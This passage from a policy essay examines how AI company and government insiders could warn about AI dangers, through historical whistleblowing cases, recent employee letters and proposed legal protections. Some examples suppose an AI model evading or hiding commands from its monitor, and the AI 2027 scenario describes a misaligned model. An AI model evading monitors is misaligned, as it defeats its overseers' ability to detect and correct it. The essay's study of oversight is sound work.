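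Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), it passed through two other people before reaching him, and he did not send it to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, until August. Stimson was abroad with Truman, so his assistant filed it as "Secret", and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. The signers used an authorised channel, but the officials who ran it were the ones whose plans they opposed.

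The Army's case for secrecy was reasonable before Hiroshima, because anyone who read the petition would learn that the United States had atomic bombs. Military authorities therefore stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, another project site. Some staff at a laboratory there drafted a counter-petition, which said that Szilard had endangered the project's security and that the United States should use the bomb to save American lives.

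That reason no longer applied after 6 August. On 11 August Szilard told the Army he would no longer treat the petition as classified and gave it two days to identify any military secret in the text. By his account, the Army agreed. He offered the petition to the journal *Science*, provided the White House did not object, but on 25 August he told the editors he could not yet release it.

The Army then tried to make the petition secret again. Szilard, who worked for the University of Chicago, wrote to its chancellor, Robert Hutchins, that the Army had asked him to mark the text "Secret" and had warned him on 28 August that publishing it would violate his employment contract. An Army receipt confirms that a Captain Murray sent Szilard a letter that day. Szilard added that the Army's definition of "Secret" included information that might harm the "prestige" of a government activity. President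 Obama's 2009 order would forbid classifying information for that reason today.

Szilard said the Army also warned him by telephone that publishing any article on the problems raised by the bomb without its approval might break his contract. He told Hutchins that scientists should cooperate voluntarily but resist coercion.

His papers contain a separate legal warning from Colonel Kenneth Nichols, an Army engineer, who wrote after Japan's surrender that the Espionage Act still applied and that "loose talk and speculation" had to be controlled. The warning covered information from the project in general and did not mention the petition. On this evidence, the Army used classification and the contract against the petition itself, and the Espionage Act as a more general threat.

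These warnings delayed the petition but did not silence the scientists. In a September letter, now in the papers of Szilard (1945), Groves warned Hutchins of "grave security hazards" at a planned conference on the bomb, but the conference went ahead. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed another dissenting report from the Chicago laboratory in May 1946. By June, the War Department appeared willing to let the signers decide whether to release the petition.

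The Army never charged Szilard. The Nuclear Museum reports that few of the petition's signers continued in weapons work after the war, because many could not get a clearance and others had moral objections. It gives no figures for similar scientists who did not sign, so the petition's effect on the signers' careers is uncertain. But scientists who later heard about signers being unable to get a clearance might well have decided not to sign petitions themselves.

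### The right to warn

In June 2024, shortly after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This was the first widely noticed demand for protection by AI employees. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to create an anonymous way to report risks, and to let staff raise concerns with regulators and the public as long as they protected trade secrets.

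Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". They agreed that employees should release no more than necessary, and would have given up this protection once a company had an adequate anonymous process for reporting concerns. Companies could not have granted the same freedom for classified information, because only the government can waive its secrecy rules.

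The signers also complained that people lack protection when they report dangers that don't involve breaking the law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) later gave the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy.

Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. This suggests they feared retaliation, but 13 people who chose to sign such a letter cannot represent everyone in the industry.

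One of the named signers was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused OpenAI's exit agreement. He and four co-authors later wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario about the development of superintelligence that includes a leak. In it, an AI company called OpenBrain finds evidence that its most advanced model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A whistleblower gives an internal memo about this to the New York Times. The public is alarmed, and the government sets up a committee to oversee the company.

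The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee slows the work down, and in the other it lets the work continue and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. The leak gives outsiders a chance to intervene but doesn't determine what they do. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that anyone would leak such a memo. It also doesn't explain how the whistleblower overcame the fear of prison.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

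In July 2026, a much larger group of AI employees spoke openly about the dangers of their work by signing "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the list made on 28 July has 1,134 signers, 867 of them named (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62.

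Hundreds of people attached their names and employers to a public statement that AI might need slowing down. This is good evidence that AI companies have not frightened their staff into complete silence about danger. The signatories included Coxon, as well as Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, who had both signed the 2024 letter by name.

The signed statement is weaker evidence that insiders feel free to report a particular danger, because the signers revealed no test results, incidents or trade secrets. They did not accuse their employers of wrongdoing, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

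The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By the next day both companies had endorsed the statement, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi. Employees who publicly agreed with their chief executive were unlikely to lose their jobs for it.

Even so, 267 people (24%) signed anonymously. About half of the signatories did so on an earlier letter, in which Google and OpenAI employees supported Anthropic when the Pentagon was threatening to label it a supply chain risk. Engadget counted more than 450 signatures on that letter, nearly 400 of them from Google. The higher anonymous share may mean that people hide their names more often when they oppose the government or when their employer might disagree. But the two letters drew on different mixes of companies, and some people may prefer privacy.

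### Could a classified project produce such a letter?

The staff of a classified project would find it much harder to write a letter like "Pacing the Frontier", which relied on the claim that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. In a secret project, that claim could be classified. Szilard's petition had a similar problem because it revealed the existence of the bomb. The staff would probably have to submit their text for review, and officials could remove the sentence that explained why the matter was urgent.

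The names of insiders who raised concerns could also be secret. When Szilard offered his petition to *Science*, he explained that security rules barred him from naming the signers. Readers would have had to take his word that the signers existed and knew what they were talking about.

Compartmentation would reduce the number of possible signers too, as it did for Szilard's petition. An engineer maintaining one part of a secret AI system might not know how capable the whole system was. The few people who did know would probably have the most to lose if the government revoked their clearances.

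Staff on a classified project could still protest internally. Szilard collected dozens of signatures inside the Manhattan Project, and the Army did not prosecute the signers. Today's staff would also have inspectors general and the intelligence committees, which did not exist in their present form during the war. Staff could therefore write their own version of "Pacing the Frontier", but the public might not see it until after officials had made the decision.

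### Spies and mistaken reporters

The main argument against leniency is that it would also protect people who do not deserve it. A spy caught with secret files could claim to have been preparing a complaint. Enforcers cannot be certain what someone intended, so any exception for good intentions gives guilty people a possible excuse. An honest insider could also reveal a secret needlessly, after misunderstanding a test or not knowing that another team had already fixed the fault.

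A serious problem with excusing sincere leaks is that insiders may be mistaken. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets and pays for useful reports of wrongdoing, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year but gave awards to only 47 people, according to figures cited by Beri and Baker. A tip can be true without earning an award, but a large share of the tips must have been of little use. If insiders at AI companies were wrong as often, and the law excused every sincere leak, they could reveal many secrets for each danger they exposed.

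This objection is much weaker against leniency for authorised reports. An inspector general can reject a mistaken report and keep it secret, whereas a newspaper cannot take back what it has printed. Suppose insiders with concerns are right 30% of the time, and correcting a real problem is worth 10 units to society. If a leak has a 50% chance of getting a real problem corrected, its expected benefit is 1.5 units. A report to the well-run channel, with a 25% chance, has an expected benefit of 0.75 units. But if each leak does 3 units of damage and each report takes up 0.1 units' worth of officials' time, society loses 1.5 units from the average leak and gains 0.65 from the average report.

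The result depends on how much damage the leak does. If it did only 0.5 units of damage, it would be worth 1 on average, more than a report to the authorised channel. Anyone who wants heavy penalties for all leaks therefore has to believe either that most leaks are very damaging or that the authorised channels work well.

Leniency for authorised reports would do little to help a spy, since it would not cover passing anything to a foreign government. It might help someone who had been hoarding files and claimed to be preparing a complaint. Investigators could ask whether that person had contacted an inspector general and whether the files were relevant to the complaint. Edward Snowden would have struggled to show that his files were relevant.

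The hardest case is an insider who has tried the authorised channel and failed. If officials reject her complaint without fully explaining why, she cannot tell whether they have ignored a real danger or know something she doesn't. A rule that excused her for going to the press would help if she was right, but it would also excuse an equally sincere colleague who had the same experience and was wrong.

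## Proposals for protecting both secrets and warnings

If an insider goes to the press after officials have rejected her complaint, some reformers would let a court decide afterwards whether she was right. Others would improve the official channels so that insiders have less reason to leak, or limit how much information about AI safety a government may keep secret.

### Benkler's public-interest defence

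In *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers* (2014), the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler proposes that Congress let leakers defend themselves by showing that the public needed the information. The defendant would have to prove that one could reasonably see the leaked facts as evidence of a substantial violation of law or of "systemic error, incompetence, or malfeasance". She would also have to prove that she took reasonable steps to limit the harm and chose a recipient likely to make the information public.

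To win, the government would then need clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than in most civil cases, that the leak threatened specific, imminent and substantial harm that outweighed its benefits. Harm from exposing the wrongdoing would not count. If it did, the government could defeat the defence most easily when its misconduct was shocking enough to cause riots abroad.

Under this test, what the leak exposed matters more than the leaker's motive. Samuel Morison, who gave satellite photographs to a British magazine, said he wanted to persuade Americans to spend more on the military. Benkler would deny him the defence even if he was sincere, because the photographs exposed no failure by the US government. Benkler would also exclude leaks to private parties and to foreign governments, including allies.

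Benkler argues that people who work in secret can reinforce one another's mistakes, and that overseers who learn only what an agency tells them may do the same. His main example is the NSA's warrantless surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Until early 2006, the chief judge was the only member of the surveillance court who knew about the programme. The government replaced it in 2007, after newspapers exposed it. Benkler thinks this timing strongly suggests, but does not prove, that the leaks caused the change.

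Benkler also applied his test to 22 earlier leaks and whistleblowing cases, and the results mostly matched how the government had treated them. Daniel Ellsberg would have qualified. Morton Seligman, a naval officer who leaked decoded Japanese plans in 1942, would not have, because he exposed no wrongdoing and could have revealed that the United States was reading Japan's codes. This supports the test only modestly, because Benkler knew the cases when he designed it.

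Leaks of whole archives are harder to defend. An insider may copy thousands of files to expose one programme, as Edward Snowden did. Benkler would accept that she had limited the harm if she gave the files to a news organisation experienced in handling secrets. The editors would then decide what to publish, although they would know less than the agency about which details were dangerous. Benkler replies that leaking would remain a crime and the insider would risk losing in court. Even if she won, she might first spend years awaiting trial and hundreds of thousands of dollars on lawyers.

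Officials also object that such trials would reveal more secrets. Benkler would let courts use documents that newspapers had already published and let judges examine some evidence in private. If the government still withheld relevant evidence, the court would normally dismiss the charges unless the government proved that imminent harm would follow. This would protect defendants from secret evidence, but it could make the most sensitive leaks the hardest to prosecute.

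Benkler's defence would need changes before it could protect many AI insiders. He lists subjects for which courts should presume that disclosure serves the public, including surveillance, human rights violations and decisions about war. AI safety is not on the list, and he expects judges to accept few leaks about other subjects. His test also concerns failures by the government, but the engineer's leak would mainly expose a company, because her managers are hiding a fault from the agency.

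*The Public Interest Defense*, an article from a Northwestern University law journal, describes a proposal by Heidi Kitrosser, a law professor there. She wants judges to weigh the public interest in a leak against its harm without simply accepting the government's account of the harm. Congress has shown little interest in any version of a public interest defense, and according to the article, even narrower reforms to protect the press have stalled in Congress.

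### The Tshwane Principles and Canada's law

The *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), usually called the Tshwane Principles, would protect more warnings. They would let officials report dangers to public health and safety, as well as crimes and abuses, to an independent oversight body without telling their managers first. Twenty-two organisations, including Amnesty International and the International Commission of Jurists, helped to draft the principles, which do not bind any government.

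An official could go public if that body failed to investigate effectively or give a reasonable response in time. She could go public immediately if the danger was serious and imminent, or if she reasonably feared that an official report would lead to reprisals or the destruction of evidence. She would have to reveal no more than necessary and reasonably believe that the benefit to the public outweighed the harm. If she failed to meet one of these conditions, she could still ask a court to weigh the benefit against the harm.

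These rules would help an engineer who had found a real danger and received no useful answer. They would also protect a colleague who reasonably but wrongly believed there was a danger, and no court could undo the disclosure. The drafters accept this risk but try to reduce it by requiring officials to investigate complaints and tell the insider what they have done.

Canada's *Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act* (2019) has a narrower public-interest defence for people who disclose certain intelligence secrets. The person must have aimed to reveal an offence that she reasonably believed someone had committed, was committing or was about to commit while working for the Canadian government. The public interest in disclosure must also outweigh the interest in secrecy.

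A Canadian court can weigh the public interest in a disclosure against the interest in secrecy only if the insider first raised her concern through official channels, according to *Public Interest Defence*, a guide from OCSEC, the former watchdog for Canada's signals intelligence agency. She must take her concern to the head of her department or, if that isn't practical, to the Deputy Attorney General. If she hears nothing within a reasonable time, she must go to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency and again allow a reasonable time for a response. She can skip these steps only if the disclosure was necessary to prevent death or grievous bodily harm.

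Because the defence requires an offence, it excludes most AI dangers. A Canadian intelligence officer who discovered that a model was evading its monitor could not use it unless someone had committed a crime. The Act also deals mainly with cases where officials don't respond, and it is unclear whether she may go public if they give an answer she thinks is wrong. No one appears to have won a case with the defence, so courts have had little chance to settle the question.

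### Penalties graded by recipient and harm

Legislators could also reduce the penalties for some leaks without excusing them. Under the Tshwane Principles, people who leak to the public would normally face only measures such as dismissal or the loss of a clearance. A country that still wanted criminal penalties should confine them to leaks that involve narrow categories of information and pose a real risk of significant harm, and should make them proportionate to that harm. Benkler suggests about two years in prison, the sentence Morison received, as a starting point for press leaks that fail his test.

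One possible category in the principles is intellectual property in which the government has an ownership interest and whose disclosure could harm national security. The weights of a model built in a government project could qualify, but a private company's weights probably would not, even if the government used the model for secret work.

Critics of lighter penalties for press leaks point out that foreign governments read newspapers too, but a published leak also shows the owner what it has lost. An agency that sees its codes in a newspaper can change them, whereas one that has lost them to a spy may keep using them for years. This case for lighter penalties does not apply to model weights, because the owner cannot make a published copy useless and every rival gets access at once. A law that based penalties only on who received the leak could therefore punish the most damaging leak of weights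 too lightly.

Harm is a better guide, but it is hard to measure, especially soon after a leak. Benkler would make the government prove harm because officials hold most of the evidence and have often exaggerated the damage. Prosecutors might then avoid cases in which presenting that proof would cause further harm.

Grading penalties could most help people who try to report lawfully. The invented insider who could leak or use a well-run channel stayed silent when the penalty for leaking reached 16, partly because a mistake in a lawful report might bring the same penalty. If the law removed that penalty for honest mistakes in reports to authorised recipients, the channel would be worth 1.3 to her (2.5 for the chance of correction, minus 1.2 for the risk of reprisal), however severe the penalty for leaking. She would leak if the penalty for leaking was below 7.4 and report lawfully if it was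 higher. But a badly run channel would still be worth −0.2 to her, so she would not use it.

### Unclassified summaries of safety incidents

An insider needs less protection if the government has no right to hide the danger. Obama's order has no rule against classifying AI safety incidents, but Congress or the president could add one. The rule might require agencies to keep the basic facts of an incident unclassified and promptly publish a version of the incident report without the sensitive details.

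The Tshwane Principles already set a general rule that a government entitled to withhold part of a document must release the rest and indicate how much it has withheld, for example in pages. They also recommend that officials answer requests for information within 20 working days, and faster when someone needs the information to protect a person's life or liberty.

In the engineer's case, the public version could report that a model on a government network had run commands its monitor did not record, and that the supplier was working on a fix. It would leave out the agency, its tasks and the method the model used.

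An attacker might learn from even a short summary that the monitor had a weakness. Charnock and colleagues also warn that details of safeguards could help a misaligned model evade them. An agency could delay publication until the company had repaired the fault, but it would need to set a deadline. Some faults might take years to repair, and managers could use an unfinished repair as an excuse for silence.

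Who removes the sensitive details matters just as much. An agency might cut facts that embarrass it, as the Army tried to do with Leo Szilard's petition. The Tshwane Principles let an agency object to a passage in an independent oversight body's report but leave the final decision to that body.

A classification rule alone would not fully protect an insider who described an incident before it was officially disclosed. Congress would also have to amend the Espionage Act, which does not depend on whether information is classified. Even then, a company could still enforce its trade secret rights and confidentiality agreements.

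### Cleared recipients who understand AI

An insider gains little from a lawful channel if nobody who receives her evidence can understand it. Benkler describes NSA briefings on surveillance, held in secure rooms where members of Congress could not take notes. Most members had no staff with the clearances and training to explain the technical details. He calls this "oversight theater". An official might understand a phone records programme after a good briefing, but to check the engineer's claim, someone would have to compare machine logs and probably run the model again.

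The Tshwane Principles would let overseers with suitable clearances inspect every relevant record, technology and system, whatever its classification, and would give them the money, staff and technical resources to interpret what they found. For AI, this could mean a small permanent team of engineers with its own secure computers and direct access to the agencies' models. No current US inspector general appears to have all of these.

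Officials may object that more reviewers mean more potential leakers. A small team would add only a small risk. Suppose 100 people know a secret and each has a 0.1% chance of disclosing it in a year. Adding 20 reviewers raises the chance of a leak from 9.5% to 11.3%. The extra risk could be much larger if the same 20 people had access to every secret AI project, because one disloyal reviewer could expose every project. An agency could reduce this danger by giving reviewers access only to the cases they were working on.

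The principles would also require overseers to investigate each complaint and tell the insider about their progress and the steps they had taken or recommended. If overseers rejected a complaint, they might be unable to reveal why, but they could still tell the engineer that someone with full access had repeated her tests, or that a named official had accepted the risk. She could still disagree with the decision, but she would have more reason to trust it than if she had heard nothing.

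### An AI whistleblower office

Beri and Baker propose a single office to receive and investigate reports from the whole AI industry. Whistleblowers could contact it anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform. The law would ban reprisals. Officials could offer witness protection to people threatened with violence, and could give special visas to whistleblowers abroad. A separate advice service would help insiders decide whether they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would be useful because an engineer in a new field may recognise a dangerous model without knowing which rule applies to it.

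The office would also pay whistleblowers a share of the fines resulting from their reports. US financial regulators pay 10–30%. Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI unless fines are very large, because whistleblowers may give up exceptionally well-paid careers. The reward must be smaller than the fine. Otherwise a whistleblower and a company could agree to break the law, collect the reward and share the profit.

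Rewards may attract false reports. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than how many of them succeed. If innocent companies often had to pay fines, they would have less reason to obey the law. The office would therefore need enough staff to check reports properly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has had only 30 to 50 people to sort the tips it receives, which in 2024 would have meant 500 to 830 tips each.

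Beri and Baker base their argument for rewards more on economic research and the SEC's record than on their own 30 cases. Only four of the whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them, while at least 26 appeared to have moral motives. The cases are also a poor guide to the demand for anonymity. Only four people sought it, but those who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous enough to be included in such a sample.

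Rewards based on fines are poorly suited to classified government work. If a company paid a $50 million fine for hiding a dangerous fault, the person who reported it could receive between $5 million and $15 million at the SEC's rates. If an intelligence agency hid the same fault in a model it ran itself, or if a danger broke no law, there would normally be no fine and therefore no reward. Even when the government could fine a contractor, a public fine might reveal the secret programme, and a sudden payment could identify the whistleblower to colleagues.

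Congress could instead pay fixed awards from a public budget, or compensate whistleblowers for lost earnings. Without a fine to base the award on, someone would have to judge how much a report was worth, and a secret award might look like a bribe from an agency trying to avoid publicity. An online platform could not receive classified evidence, so insiders in secret work would need a secure place to meet the office's staff.

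### Protected interviews under AI treaties

Governments might also let another country's inspectors speak to their AI staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check whether countries are obeying an agreement on large AI projects. Three use technical evidence from security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. The working paper had not yet gone through formal peer review.

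How useful interviews are depends on how many people a violation would involve. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. A government that secretly broke an agreement might also need help from data centre staff and chip suppliers, any of whom could report it.

Ordinary encryption may not protect insiders who report violations, since their own government could film them or tamper with their computers. Baker and colleagues therefore propose regular visits to a nearby building that the inspecting side has secured. Companies would have to send various relevant employees, not just volunteers, and every visit could be the same length. Anyone watching the building would then find it hard to tell who had reported a violation.

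Inside, an employee could check part of what her employer had declared about its work. For example, the employer might put a description of its training code and computing use on a guarded computer. Representatives of both sides would supervise her without seeing the screen. She could then tell the inspectors whether the description matched her own work. The inspectors could take away only a cryptographic hash, a short code that doesn't reveal the description but lets them check whether the employer had given them the same one elsewhere.

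Both sides would agree in advance which questions inspectors could ask. An employee could describe a violation in general terms and explain how to investigate it, but she could hand over models, data or code only through technology designed to keep them confidential. If inspectors pressed her for trade secrets, she could tell her employer.

This would protect weights much better than algorithmic insights. An employee who wanted to help the other country could explain a valuable technique in a few sentences and would have no reason to report the conversation. Recording every interview would make such leaks harder, but it would also expose honest whistleblowers. The inspected country would have to decide whether the agreement was worth the risk of leaks.

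Interviews can also fail if a government confines a violation to a small, loyal group. Baker and colleagues think compartmentation might be enough to make interviews fail, and they expect AI systems to replace some of the engineers who could otherwise report a violation. They therefore recommend combining interviews with technical checks. To cheat on those checks, a government would need more accomplices, such as people to tamper with the chips.

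### How the proposals compare

The table compares the proposals as their designers describe them, or in the most practical form where nobody has written a full design.

| Proposal | Could a spy exploit it? | Does it reach dangers that break no law? | Does it work against the government itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benkler's defence | Hardly, because it excludes foreign recipients | Yes, for serious government failures | Yes, in court |
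| Tshwane Principles | Mainly by publishing secrets alongside real wrongdoing | Yes | Yes, if the courts and overseers are independent |
| Canada's defence | Hardly, because of its strict conditions | No | Yes, but only for offences |
| Graded penalties | Yes, if publishing secrets brings a lighter sentence | Yes | Partly, because prosecutors still choose the charges |
| Unclassified summaries | Only for clues about weaknesses | Yes | Only if an independent body can overrule the agency |
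| Cleared technical recipients | Yes, by recruiting a reviewer | Yes, if their powers cover such dangers | Only if they are independent of the agency |
| AI whistleblower office | Only by recruiting its staff or sending false reports | Not with rewards based on fines | Poorly, because agencies seldom pay fines |
| Protected interviews | Yes, by passing on insights in conversation | Only if an agreement forbids them | Yes, for violations of the agreement |

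A spy gains little from a defence that covers only public disclosures, because publication warns the owner and gives the secret to every country. A hostile insider might still publish damaging secrets with evidence of wrongdoing. Under the Tshwane Principles, her motive would not disqualify her, but a court could consider whether she revealed more than necessary.

Dangers that break no law are difficult for a different reason, because a court or overseer has no rule to compare the conduct with and must decide how much danger is too much. Under a law that protected reports of serious danger, one judge might rule for the technician in Texas, while another might call the same report a disagreement about engineering. Clear safety standards for AI would make such cases easier to judge and would turn some lawful dangers into violations.

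When a warning concerns the government itself, a court offers the most independence, but usually only after prosecutors have charged someone with leaking. An independent overseer could act sooner, though formal independence alone would not be enough. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog for counterterrorism programmes, in its present form in 2007, but it did not begin work until May 2013, days before Snowden's first disclosures. Benkler attributes at least four and a half years of the delay to slow nominations by Presidents Bush and Obama.
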